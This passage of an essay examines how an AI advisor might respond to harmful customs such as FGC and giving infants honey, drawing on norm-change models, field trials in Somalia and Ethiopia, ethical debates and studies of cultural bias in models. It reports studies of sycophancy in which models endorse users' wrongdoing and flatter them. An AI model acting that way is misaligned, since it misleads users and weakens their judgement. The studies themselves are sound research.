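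The choice discussed so far is whether to cut, but families in Somalia, where 98% of women have undergone FGC, choose between two forms of cutting. The severe form, which Somalis call Pharaonic, is infibulation, in which the cutter removes tissue and closes the wound so that only a small opening remains. In the other, called Sunna, which is mild only by comparison, the cutter removes tissue without closing the wound. Reformers disagree about whether a milder form hastens the end of a practice or delays it.

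Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025), in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions*, built a model to answer this. The total value to a family of choosing practice i is:

v_i = u_i − Σ_j (s_ji × p_j)

- v_i is the total value of practice i to the family, once it has counted what other people will think.
- u_i is the intrinsic value of the practice, meaning what it would be worth to the family if nobody else cared. Better health raises it.
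- p_j is the share of the population that chooses practice j.
- s_ji is the penalty that someone who chooses j imposes on someone who chooses i, through gossip, say, or by refusing a marriage. People who choose the same practice impose no penalty on each other.
- Σ_j means adding up over all the practices people might choose.

The social part of the formula is therefore the average penalty a family can expect from the people around it. Families reconsider from time to time, for example when another daughter reaches the usual age for the practice, and choose the option that has the highest value at that point.

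Suppose at the start that everyone practises the severe form. A family that keeps to it pays no penalty and gets u_severe. A family that moves to the mild form gets u_mild, less the penalty between severe and mild. Moving pays if

u_mild − u_severe > penalty between severe and mild

Once everybody practises the mild form, the same reasoning shows that stopping altogether pays if

u_none − u_mild > penalty between mild and none

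The mild form is a stepping stone when both conditions hold and families would not have gone straight from the severe form to abandoning the practice. If only the condition for leaving the severe form holds, the mild form becomes the new norm.

In this example, the intrinsic values are 0 for severe, 4 for mild and 7 for none. The penalty is 3 between severe and mild, 2 between mild and none, and 8 between severe and none.

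| Where everyone starts | Value of severe | Value of mild | Value of none | What families do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 7 − 8 = −1 | Move to mild |
| Mild, with a penalty of 2 for stopping | 0 − 3 = −3 | 4 | 7 − 2 = 5 | Stop altogether |
| Mild, with a penalty of 4 for stopping | 0 − 3 = −3 | 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 | Stay with mild |

When the penalty between the mild form and none is 2, families who adopt the mild form go on to abandon the practice. When the penalty is 4, they stay with the mild form, because they would gain only 3 by stopping. The health effects are the same in both cases.

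Even when the mild form eventually leads families to stop, this may not be apparent at first. Let q be the share of families that have moved from the severe form to the mild one, before any have stopped. With the penalty of 2, the mild form is worth 1 + 3q and stopping is worth −1 + 6q, so stopping becomes the better choice only when q exceeds two-thirds. Until then, a survey would find no families who had stopped, and an evaluator might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the mild form had become permanent.

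A mild norm can also be harder to shift than the severe norm it replaced. With the penalty of 4, stopping becomes the better choice for everyone once more than one family in eight has committed to stopping. If the mild form had never existed, one family in sixteen would have been enough to break the severe norm, because the gain from stopping would have been 7 rather than 3. The mild norm does girls less harm while it lasts, however.

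*A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, works out what this means for policy. In the model, offering a milder practice cannot make matters worse if people are locked into the severe one. But if they would have abandoned the severe practice directly, the milder one can slow or stop the change. In the example, lowering the penalty between severe and none from 8 to 6.5 makes stopping directly worth 0.5, which is enough for families to leave the severe form. But if the mild form were available, they would choose it instead because it is worth 1, and the penalty of 4 would keep them there.

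The model also assumes that, without social pressure, families would prefer no cutting to the mild form. But a family that believes its religion requires Sunna would still prefer the mild form. If most families believe this, the mild form will persist even where nobody would criticise them for stopping, and coordination will not help.

### What happened in Somalia

Gulesci and colleagues surveyed 4,130 households in 141 Somali communities. Until the 1990s, nearly all girls who underwent cutting had the severe form. After human-rights campaigns, religious leaders began to reject that form and endorse the milder Sunna as consistent with Islam, and most families switched within a few years. This switch is consistent with the model, and the researchers wanted to know whether families would go on to abandon Sunna too.

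In the 2021 version, they were fairly hopeful about places where people expected little punishment for leaving a daughter uncut, because the data there were consistent with a further move towards stopping. They are less hopeful in the published version. La Ferrara (2025) explains two of the tests behind it in *Changing Harmful Norms*, her slides for a lecture. If Sunna were a stepping stone to stopping, families should have increasingly preferred no cutting to Sunna as the severe form disappeared. The researchers found the reverse after allowing for how many girls were already uncut. They also estimated the model's values and penalties from the data and ran the process forward, and it settled on Sunna.

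These projections rest on few data points, 38 in the yearly analysis, and assume that the pressures on families stay the same. The researchers think the outcome can change. When they simulated a policy that moved 10% of families from Sunna to no cutting, the rest eventually followed. Gulesci likewise said in an interview for Trinity College Dublin's *Research Insights* that convincing a relatively small proportion of people could start a wider change.

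### Telling people what others really think

People can also be wrong about how much disapproval they face. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most others do not. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a study in Saudi Arabia in which more than 80% of the married men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but more than 90% underestimated how many others agreed. Men who learned the true figure were substantially more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. An advisor could in principle tell people such a figure in one sentence, so it matters whether the method works for FGC.

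Gichohi and colleagues tried it in Ethiopia, first surveying 3,145 mothers and fathers in five regions. Among parents who said that girls in their village should not be cut, almost half already had a daughter who had been cut, and about a quarter of those with uncut daughters still planned to have it done. Parents generally overestimated their neighbours' support for cutting, and those who overestimated it most were the most likely to plan it for their daughters.

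About two and a half years later the researchers returned. Interviewers used a short script to tell a random two-thirds of the parents in the experiment how many women or men out of 100 in a nearby community had disagreed that girls should undergo cutting. The figure ranged from 57 to 97. The researchers left out parents who already believed opposition was higher than the figure they would have heard, because the message might have made them more favourable to the practice.

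The script had no detectable effect on what parents thought of cutting, or on how much support they thought it had in their own village. But it did affect fathers' plans. Among fathers who did not hear the script, 36% planned to have a daughter cut, and the share was 8 percentage points lower among those who did. Fathers who heard the script were also 4 points less likely to say they would have an imaginary future daughter cut. Mothers' plans did not measurably change.

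The 8-point result is tentative. It comes from only 246 fathers, since few had an uncut daughter of the right age. The researchers also tested four main outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would look impressive by chance. After correction for this, the effect on plans is only weakly significant. The evidence for an effect on answers about an imaginary daughter is somewhat stronger, but it too weakens when the correction also counts the tests on mothers. The fathers were also stating intentions, just after hearing in the same interview that other people opposed cutting. Some may have given the answer they thought was wanted, although the effect was no larger among fathers who generally tend to give socially approved answers.

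Between the two surveys, support for cutting among these parents fell from 52% to about 15%, whether or not they heard the script. Gichohi and colleagues suspect that the drop reflects both a real change in opinion and a growing reluctance to admit support.

A larger trial in Somalia measured what parents did. Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*, report on meetings in 141 communities, with men and women meeting separately. A pilot had shown that most people supported Sunna, so telling them the truth about it would hardly have discouraged them. The researchers therefore asked only about infibulation. Participants voted anonymously on whether to end it and guessed how the others had voted, with a payment for the closest guesses. According to the trial's registration, *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*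 (2019), the researchers then assigned the communities by chance to four groups:

- In 35 communities the meeting ended after the vote.
- In 36 the facilitator announced the result.
- In 34 the facilitator drew a circle on the ground and asked everyone who favoured abandonment to step inside.
- In 36 the facilitator announced the result and then drew the circle.

On average, people had overestimated support for infibulation. Two years later, about 4% of girls in the control communities had undergone it. Girls in communities that heard the result were 39% less likely to have done so, a difference of less than two percentage points. Many of the families concerned had chosen Sunna instead. La Ferrara's slides also combine cuts already made with cuts that parents planned. On that measure, the fall in infibulation could be due to chance, but the share of daughters who were uncut, with no plan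 to cut them, rose by 3.2 percentage points from 3.6%. Nearly nine in ten daughters in the control communities had undergone Sunna or were due to.

The circle had no effect on average because results differed between meetings. In meetings where people had guessed that many others wanted to end infibulation, many stepped in, and 2.1% of girls later underwent it, compared with 4.9% in similar control communities. Where people had guessed that few others did, fewer stepped in, and the rate was 5.4%, compared with 3.8% in the control communities. The rise may be chance, but a nearly empty circle could also confirm what people feared. Announcing the vote before drawing the circle worked no better than announcing it alone.

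In 81% of communities, at least as many people stepped into the circle as had privately voted to abandon the practice, so a full circle doesn't prove that people are convinced.

The Somali result was probably firmer than the Ethiopian one because participants learned about their own community rather than a nearby one, and they learned together, so each knew the neighbours had heard it too. Telling individuals about public opinion does not reliably work for other subjects. Geiger and colleagues (2025) told people in 11 countries the true level of public agreement on climate change and found little effect beyond a slightly greater willingness to speak up.

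Whose opinion people hear may also matter. A trial in Egypt, registered as *Trading Rights for Rings*, is designed to tell young married people what unmarried men think about FGC and marriage. If parents fear that their daughter will not find a husband, those men's views should influence them more than their neighbours' views.

### What a private conversation can change

In the stepping-stone model, an AI advisor can affect how much a family values a practice and correct the family's beliefs about other people, but it cannot change what the neighbours do or how they treat someone who stops. In the invented village where everyone practises the mild form and the penalty for stopping is 4, health information that raised the value of stopping from 7 to 7.5 would not change any family's decision. It would have to raise the value above 8. Information can therefore overcome a norm, but a family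 may be fully persuaded by it and still continue the practice.

A private chat also cannot do what the Somali meetings did, because a woman who learns from a chatbot that most of her neighbours oppose a practice does not know whether they have learned it too. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott argue that popular television has an advantage because viewers can assume that most people around them saw the same programme. An operator could get some of that benefit by having a local radio station broadcast the share of people who oppose the practice and using the chatbot to answer questions about it.

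The figure has to be accurate for the local area, and a model will seldom have one that is. Gichohi and colleagues report that in Ethiopia's Somali region 99% of women have undergone FGC, and nearly three-quarters of those have undergone infibulation. In Amhara the overall share is 62%, and infibulation accounts for fewer than a tenth of cases. A national average would mislead families in both regions. An accurate local figure may also be discouraging. The researchers in Ethiopia and Somalia could leave out people or questions if the true answer would have strengthened the practice. An advisor need not volunteer such a figure, but it must answer honestly if a user asks.

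Advice to compromise needs particular care. If parents have ruled out stopping, suggesting a milder form might spare their daughter some harm, but whether an advisor should ever suggest it is also an ethical and legal question. A model that makes this suggestion to every such family is in effect setting a policy, and could help make the milder form the new norm.

An advisor is more useful where a household can change without anyone noticing, or where the user needs help with one particular person. It can help a mother work out how to raise a subject with her husband, who may be less attached to the custom than she supposes. For any of this it has to know why the family keeps the practice. A few questions will usually narrow it down:

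- "What have you heard about the risks?" If she has heard nothing, a fact may be enough.
- "What does it do for your family?" The answer may be a conviction, or a benefit that the advisor did not know about.
- "What would you use or do instead, and could you manage that every day?" This brings out cost and access.
- "Who would mind if you stopped, and what would they do?" A raised eyebrow and a broken engagement call for different advice.
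- "If the people around you stopped as well, would you want to?" A yes points to disapproval, a no to conviction or to a reason worth hearing.

A user who senses that the chatbot disapproves may say whatever will end the lecture, so the chatbot should ask why they keep the practice before it gives an opinion, unless the danger is urgent. It should also ask little at a time, because a tired mother who wanted help with her baby's sleep will not fill in a questionnaire. After one plain sentence about the risk of honey, the chatbot could ask her what her mother-in-law would say if the baby had no honey until his first birthday. If the mother thinks her mother-in-law would be glad to know, the chatbot can offer a short explanation to read to her. If she thinks her mother-in-law would be furious, more facts about botulism will not help her much, and she and the chatbot need to work out who in the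 family could raise the subject.

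## Deciding whose decision it is and whether to speak

Suppose the chatbot in Lahore has learned that the mother-in-law would take a refusal badly. It still has to decide whether it should comment on the honey. The mother asked about sleep, the custom comes from her husband's family, and the baby is the one at risk. The mother-in-law, who gives the baby the honey, isn't in the conversation.

An advisor has four options. It can answer what the person asked. It can volunteer a warning, raising a danger once without being asked. It can press, returning to the subject or continuing to argue after the person has heard the warning. It can also refuse to help with the practice. A mandate to do one of these does not automatically cover the others.

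### What each mandate permits

The simplest mandate for giving advice is a request. If the mother asks whether honey is safe, the advisor should tell her, including anything she may not like. A request also covers a little more than the person explicitly asks. Someone who buys cough syrup and mentions a heart drug expects the pharmacist to speak up if the two are dangerous together. Similarly, a mother who wants help with her baby's sleep almost certainly wants to hear that something she mentioned could paralyse him. Her request justifies a short warning about a serious danger, but not the advisor's opinions on who should run the household.

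People can also consent to being pressed. A man who is giving up chewing tobacco might ask a chatbot to argue with him whenever he weakens, whereas somebody who only asks about tobacco has not agreed to that. His consent covers only what he understood, he can withdraw it at any time, and he cannot give it for his wife. The health charity with hidden instructions has no such consent, because the mother doesn't know it has an aim she could agree to. If the chatbot told her at the start that it worked for a breastfeeding programme, she could agree by continuing the conversation, though her agreement would be weak if she had no other free advice at midnight.

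Protecting someone else is the mandate that campaigners stretch most easily, since nearly everything parents do affects their children. It is stronger when the harm is grave, likely and permanent, and when the person at risk cannot object. Honey can cause infant botulism, which is rare but dangerous. The baby has no say and leaving out the honey does no harm, so a warning is clearly justified. Repeatedly urging the mother to act is harder to justify, because the pressure falls on her and may never reach the grandmother. If a parent plans to have a daughter's genitals cut, the harm is permanent and the girl may be too young to refuse, so the advisor may return to the subject and should refuse to help find a cutter.

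A legitimate public body may also have settled the matter. Unlike a private operator, a government answers to citizens, who can contest its decisions. But public bodies can disagree. *Public health round-up* reports that the heads of six United Nations bodies jointly declared in February 2026 that nothing can justify FGC. FGC is still legal in Mali, according to allAfrica's *Malian Women Resist Renewed Support for Female Genital Mutilation* (2026). Official advice can also be bad, as Botswana's formula policy showed. So a public mandate entitles an advisor to pass on the official guidance and the law, but it doesn't by itself entitle the advisor to keep pressing someone who has heard both.

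| Mandate | Answer | Volunteer a warning | Press | Refuse to help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person asked | Yes | About serious dangers in what the person said | No | Not on this ground |
| The person agreed to influence | Yes | Yes | Within the agreement, until the person ends it | If the person asked for that |
| Someone else is at risk | Yes | If the harm is serious | If the harm is grave and pressing could prevent it | If helping would contribute to grave harm |
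| A public body has decided | Yes, including the law | Where the body has authority over the user | Not by itself | If helping would be unlawful |

A stricter liberal or public-health official would judge some of these entries differently. More than one mandate can also apply at once. When an adult risks only her own health, one warning gives her what she needs to decide. Pressing her further is paternalistic, and the advisor does more good by helping her reduce the risk.

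### Judging a practice from outside

The table relies on words such as "serious" and "grave", which people from different cultures may apply differently. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks outsiders can still judge. In *Sex and Social Justice* (1999) and *Women and Human Development* (2000), she measures societies by what each person is actually able to do and be, which she calls capabilities. Her list includes living a life of normal length, bodily integrity and planning one's own life. In her view, a society fails anyone it leaves below a minimum level of these capabilities, whatever its customs.

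Nussbaum's standard is whether people have opportunities, which they remain free not to use. Someone with enough food may fast, and an adult may choose celibacy. She argues that female genital cutting (FGC) removes an opportunity before a girl can decide whether to use it. She accepts that critics must judge similar practices at home by the same standard, but not that they must first put everything right at home, because then nobody could ever criticise anyone. She also denies that FGC is comparable to Western dieting, since adults can stop dieting, while families usually impose FGC on children and it is irreversible.

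A critic can reply that Nussbaum's list is less universal than it looks, because it puts individual choice near the centre and some communities rank loyalty or religious duty higher. Nussbaum answers that a woman can still live by duty if she has choices, but has no alternative if she lacks them. This seems right for adults and stronger still for children. But it does not settle how serious a particular act is. The list includes bodily integrity, yet people who accept the list still disagree about whether a ritual prick that removes no tissue violates bodily integrity more than circumcising a boy does.

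The anthropologist Richard Shweder starts from that kind of disagreement. In "What about 'Female Genital Mutilation'?" (2000), he argues that there are real goods, among them autonomy, loyalty and sanctity, but that no way of life can have all of them in full. In his view, two societies can therefore rank these goods differently without either being mistaken, and an outsider's disgust is poor evidence of wrongdoing. People often mistake this pluralism for the view that anything goes. Shweder also argues that campaigners' medical claims went further than the evidence supported, and he points to women who value the practice, such as Fuambai Ahmadu, a Sierra Leonean-American anthropologist who chose to undergo initiation as an adult.

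Unlike Ahmadu, most girls cannot say no. People within a culture also disagree, so an outsider who wants to respect Malian culture still has to decide whose views to respect. In August 2026 a national organisation in Mali put up posters in Bamako against cutting. Within days, allAfrica reports, anonymous accounts were posting pictures of smiling men surrounded by the national colours, with slogans in favour of cutting.

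Pluralists answer that parents everywhere make permanent decisions for children, and that Western critics rarely want to ban the ones common in the West. But a society could resolve this inconsistency by protecting children from those decisions too, rather than by protecting fewer children.

Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born legal scholar, argues in *Human Rights in Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (1992) that a right has little force where people see no support for it in their own culture. But people within a culture interpret it differently, and the powerful usually present their interpretation as the only one. He therefore argues that reformers should draw on sources their neighbours already accept. Outsiders can support these reformers through a dialogue in which the outsiders also open their own practices to criticism.

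An-Na'im's test case is amputation for theft. He thinks that a devout Muslim cannot dismiss a punishment in the Koran just because foreigners find it cruel. But she can argue that Islam attaches conditions to the punishment, such as a society in which nobody steals from need, and that no existing state meets them.

Somali religious leaders encouraged a switch from infibulation to Sunna, which shows both the power and the main weakness of arguing from within the faith. The switch spared girls the worst injury, but nearly all of them still suffered a lesser one. An-Na'im could fairly answer that law without support from within also achieves little. In *Female genital mutilation/cutting burden and perceptions among asylum-seeking women in Berlin, Germany*, a mother describes how her daughter's father wanted to have the three-year-old circumcised in a country where the practice continues in secret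 despite a legal ban. The argument over Sunna can also resume, because Muslims still disagree about whether their religion calls for it.

A chatbot can tell a user which scholars in her tradition oppose a practice and why, as a reference librarian would. If it preached to her as a fellow believer, it would be claiming an authority it doesn't have, because it doesn't belong to any faith.

Sometimes the person who suffers from a practice defends it. Serene Khader wrote *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) largely for development workers who meet such people. She defines an adaptive preference as one that conflicts with a person's basic wellbeing, that the person formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably revise after reflection and in better conditions. An example is a woman who eats last and least and says she needs less food than her husband.

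Khader disagrees with the many writers who would conclude that such a woman cannot think for herself. The woman may know that she is hungry and have worked out that a quarrel could cost her the house. A development worker may suspect an adaptive preference, but should then examine it with the woman, asking what she values and what stands in her way. Khader warns against blaming a person's mind for a shortage of options, overlooking what the person gets in exchange, and mistaking an unfamiliar life for a bad one.

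The obvious worry is that a development worker who arrives with an idea of a good life can treat any disagreement as further evidence that deprivation has shaped the woman's preferences. Khader replies that the idea should be vague enough for people from many cultures to accept, and that the conversation must be able to overturn the worker's suspicion. Without such an idea, the worker would have to take every hungry woman's contentment at face value. This is a good reply when the worker can change her mind, but an AI advisor can't do that if its operator has fixed the goal in advance, even if it asks its questions gently.

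One of the women in the Berlin study, a 42-year-old from Sudan, said that her own Sunna circumcision was fine and caused no pain, but that she opposed the Pharaonic form. An advisor should not tell her that she is mistaken about her own body. But her contentment doesn't settle whether a daughter should be circumcised, since the daughter may not feel the same way.

These philosophical differences cause little conflict over giving the baby honey. The grandmother wants a healthy baby as much as any paediatrician does, so even a committed pluralist has no reason to keep quiet about the risk of botulism. They matter more when a family values a practice despite knowing its harms.

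### The dispute over campaigns against FGC

Ahmadu and Shweder, with 24 co-authors, reopened this argument in *Harms of the current global anti-FGM campaign* (Ahmadu, Bader and colleagues, 2025), an essay in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They object to what they call the "standard tale", in which every form of the practice is mutilation and every woman who has undergone it is a victim. They write mostly about immigrant families in rich countries.

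Ahmadu and colleagues also argue that the campaign against female genital cutting has made patients trust health services less. Some governments expect health workers to ask about cutting even when the patient has come about something else. Ahmadu and colleagues say this humiliates women, distracts clinicians from the illness and drives some families away from care altogether. They also describe an Australian case in which two girls underwent medical examinations and other scrutiny over six years before prosecution and defence agreed that there was no sign of injury. In England and Wales, courts can take away a family's passports on a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial requires.

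Much of the research behind this charge is qualitative, including a study of people of Somali heritage in Bristol. This research is convincing evidence that such encounters happen and of how they affect people, but weaker evidence of how common they are. Clinicians have raised the same concern. *Referrals for vulval appearance concerns*, a ten-year study of a specialist clinic in Britain, warns that safeguarding by staff without adequate training can itself do harm.

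Ahmadu and colleagues also believe that the campaign silences women. When the Western activist Fran Hosken spoke about "mutilation" at a world conference on women in Copenhagen in 1980, some African women boycotted the session. They argue that local organisations have since had to adopt the campaign's language to get money from donors. Journalists seldom quote women who remember the experience as painful but also as a celebration or something that gave them standing.

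The charge of a double standard is mainly about cosmetic surgery. Labiaplasty trims the inner lips of the vulva, and some versions fall within WHO's own definition of FGC. Surgeons in rich countries perform it legally, sometimes on girls under 18. Almost every country also permits the circumcision of boys. According to *Historicising the prohibition of vulval cutting in the UK*, a parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that Britain's ban on FGC should extend to cosmetic surgery on the vulva, because Britain could hardly tell Somalis to stop a practice that private clinics in London sell.

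The authors disagree about genital cutting. Some oppose it for both boys and girls unless it is medically necessary or strictly voluntary. Others would allow customary cutting for boys only. A third group would leave the decision to parents unless somebody can show serious harm. All three groups agree that public discussion is inaccurate and unfair.

Survivor-led groups replied angrily but did not reject everything. Naimah Hassan, writing for African Women's Rights Advocates (AWRA), agrees that the authorities have treated whole communities as suspects, and that a mother who fears an examination of her child will avoid the clinic. She also condemns the double standard over cosmetic surgery. But she objects to treating cutting as an ethical dilemma. She writes that nobody would discuss the rape of children that way, and that scholars do it here because the girls are African.

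Lolomari, who founded Women of Grace UK, argues in *I'm a survivor of female genital mutilation* that ambiguity makes professionals hesitate when a girl needs them. She considers mandatory reporting one of Britain's achievements, while Ahmadu and colleagues say it has contributed to a loss of trust. Both could be right if reporting protects some girls but frightens other families away from doctors. Neither side has shown which effect is larger, and finding out would help policy more than further argument about the word "mutilation".

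Much of the medical criticism appeared in newspapers. Ellen Gruenbaum, one of the essay's authors, and Lotte Hughes quote some of it in a reply published in *The Elephant*. Renee Hoederkamp, a doctor, wrote that she had seen the reality of the practice and complained that many of the authors were anthropologists. Doctors and midwives told *The Times* that the essay could set back decades of progress. Gruenbaum and Hughes answer that the authors include a medical doctor, that they never promoted cutting, and that they want policy to rest on accurate claims.

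In *Are 'Anti-FGM' Campaigns Harmful?*, the sociologist Burrage (2026) makes the most specific medical objection, which is that the essay pays almost no attention to deaths. She cites a University of Birmingham estimate of 44,320 excess deaths a year, or roughly 15 for every 1,000 girls cut, given her figure of about three million girls cut annually. The Birmingham researchers inferred the number from the statistical relationship between rates of cutting and rates of death, without tracing individual deaths, so it could be well off. But even a tenth of it would mean more than 4,000 girls dying each year, and an essay about harm should have dealt with the estimate.

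The dispute mixes up two claims: that the campaign does harm and that the practice is acceptable. The Australian girls' ordeal was wrong even if cutting is among the worst things a parent can do, and the Birmingham estimate, if correct, would still not justify examining girls without good evidence that anyone had cut them. AWRA and some of those who wrote the essay accept that some anti-FGC policies do harm, but still reject the practice entirely. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Rethinking the Ethics and Politics of the Global Campaign*, an account of a discussion with one of the essay's writers, Brian Earp, stresses that the speakers did not deny the harm of cutting or the case for protecting children from it.

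Critics had some reason to read the essay as more than a complaint about tactics. It reprints a list of points, including that long-term medical complications are infrequent and that many insiders regard the surgery as an aesthetic improvement. Those points bear on whether the practice is acceptable. The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2025) also objected to the essay's preferred term, "female genital practices", and mocked it as a rebranding.

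The double standard doesn't show which practice society should treat differently. *Double standards in the debate on protecting all children from genital cutting* (2026) is a response from two organisations in German-speaking Europe that work mainly to protect boys. They agree with Ahmadu and colleagues that the double standards exist, but they disagree with them on the issue itself and want all children protected.

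An AI advisor can keep the two claims separate in practice. Suppose a woman mentions that she underwent genital cutting as a child and asks about a urinary infection. The procedure may matter to the diagnosis, so the advisor can ask medically relevant questions about it, using her word for it. It has no reason to question her about her parents or tell her that she is mutilated. If she then says that her daughter is due to be cut next summer, the advisor has a girl to protect. It should say plainly that the procedure can do lasting harm, refuse to help arrange it and offer to help her prevent it, all of which it can do without insulting her family.

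### Why silence is not neutral

An advisor may say nothing about customs to avoid overreach, but recent experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with people too readily, suggest that users often hear approval when an advisor withholds judgement. Silence can still help, since a tactful silence can keep a frightened patient from leaving, so Lolomari is too sweeping in writing that "silence, ambiguity, and misplaced neutrality have never protected anyone".

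In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. They used 2,000 online forum posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they had behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. When users described harmful acts such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear side.

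The researchers then tested how this affects people. In one experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot randomly assigned to endorse their behaviour or disapprove of it. On a seven-point scale, people with the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those with the disapproving version, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Among participants who wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those with the endorsing version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those with the disapproving one. People nevertheless trusted the endorsing version more and were more willing to use it again.

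This design compares approval with disapproval, so it cannot show the effect of a chatbot that takes no side. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral condition partly because people often read "neutral" replies as approval. This is perhaps the paper's most useful observation for an advisor deciding whether to mention the honey, because a mother who describes a family custom and gets a friendly answer that passes over it may reasonably conclude that the custom is fine.

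*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral version, which used a second model call to remove the approving language from each reply. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing version did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version.

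That result qualifies the work of Cheng and colleagues. Agreement may damage judgement less than their experiments suggest, because part of the gap came from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite. Or a neutral reply may leave people about where agreement would. The two teams also asked different questions, one about blame and the other about making amends. Either way, an advisor meant to make someone reconsider cannot rely on a neutral reply to do it.

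Ibrahim and colleagues found other effects over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations, mostly about possibly unwise things they had done or might do. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeing chatbot became more willing to take personal problems to it instead of to friends and family, and slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others. The differences are small, but such effects would be a problem for an advisor whose advice works only if a mother talks to her husband's family.

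Some of the evidence is encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot flattered them and gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they hadn't. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chats to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

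The likely reason is that the chatbot still told people things they had not considered. It gave about 61 arguments on the other side for every 100 on the user's side, and it made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The benefit shrank when the researchers instructed the model to flatter more. This suggests that leaving out the other side matters more than being agreeable. Consistent with that, Cheng and colleagues found that making replies warmer did not change how much approval swayed people's judgement of themselves. The chatbot result does not refute their work, because people have more pride at stake in quarrels with relatives than in choices about money.

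None of these teams studied customs or measured what happens when a chatbot ignores a danger that somebody mentions. The two studies of personal conflicts recruited only Americans, and a young mother in Lahore may interpret an advisor's silence differently. Still, the practical lesson is fairly clear, which is that an advisor can be kind as long as its reply includes the relevant fact.

Suppose the chatbot does mention botulism, and the mother answers that her mother-in-law raised six healthy children on honey. If the chatbot replied "She obviously knows babies", it would please the mother but also imply that the custom is safe. It would do better to acknowledge that the six children were healthy and explain that most babies who eat honey never fall ill, so even a careful grandmother could go a lifetime without seeing a case of botulism.

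## Testing the advisor for one culture's assumptions

Once the mother in Lahore knows about botulism, she may ask the chatbot what to say to her mother-in-law. Advice to set a firm boundary would be based on the assumption that a young wife can overrule an older woman in the house they share, and would want to. The chatbot could give this advice even if nobody at the company that built the model chose that assumption.

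The anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes a similar case in Asia Times. A friend asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a family dispute. The reply was in perfect Indonesian, but it advised him to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin, who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years, regards these as American ideas. He writes that Indonesian family life tends to give more weight to consensus and harmony.

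This is one friend's recollection, and some Indonesians would welcome the advice. Barkin's tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more informative. When he asked the models to define *malu*, an Indonesian word close to "shame", they acknowledged its social side. When he used the word in describing a situation, they treated it as a private emotion to manage through self-reflection and confidence-building. The title of another paper, *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), describes much the same gap. An operator who asks a model about Indonesian customs may therefore get excellent answers but learn little about the advice it gives.

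### Where the assumptions come from

One likely source of these assumptions is the training text. About 90% of the text used to train Llama 2, an older Meta model, was English, according to Barkin's article, and Arabic makes up less than 1% of large training datasets. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) adds that English-language advice comes largely from self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, which tend to favour the individual.

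The people who rate a model's answers may also introduce one culture's assumptions. Developers pay them to compare replies, then train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. If most raters come from individualist societies, replies that affirm the user's independence may score higher. Developers also write principles for their models, and Jeripity Venkata thinks Anthropic's principles for Claude favour personal autonomy. He did not test any of these explanations, and outsiders rarely can because the big companies publish little about their training data.

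Training a model on other material replaces one set of assumptions with another. Barkin cites research on how models respond to a disagreement at work. Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen tend to advise silence or indirect phrasing, while Western models recommend correcting the colleague directly but in private.

### How suggestions changed Indian writers' English

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on people. It recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Each participant wrote short pieces in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a short message asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, a random subset saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which they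 could accept or ignore.

The system's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions often described worship and ritual. Those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which is accurate but could describe many festivals.

The researchers measured the change by turning each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then comparing the lists. Average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, where 1 means identical. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing (effect size 0.22) more than they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing (0.12).

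The researchers also trained a simple program to predict each writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For just the emails, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, even though an email about leave need not mention food or festivals. Always answering "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions, so the program could barely distinguish those writers by country.

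These results are less precise than they look, because there were only 65 assisted emails and the similarity scores come from thousands of comparisons among the same few dozen people. Completing a sentence is also different from giving advice. The results apply most closely to a chatbot that helps the mother draft a message to her mother-in-law, because she might send words that neither woman would normally use.

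### What newer models do

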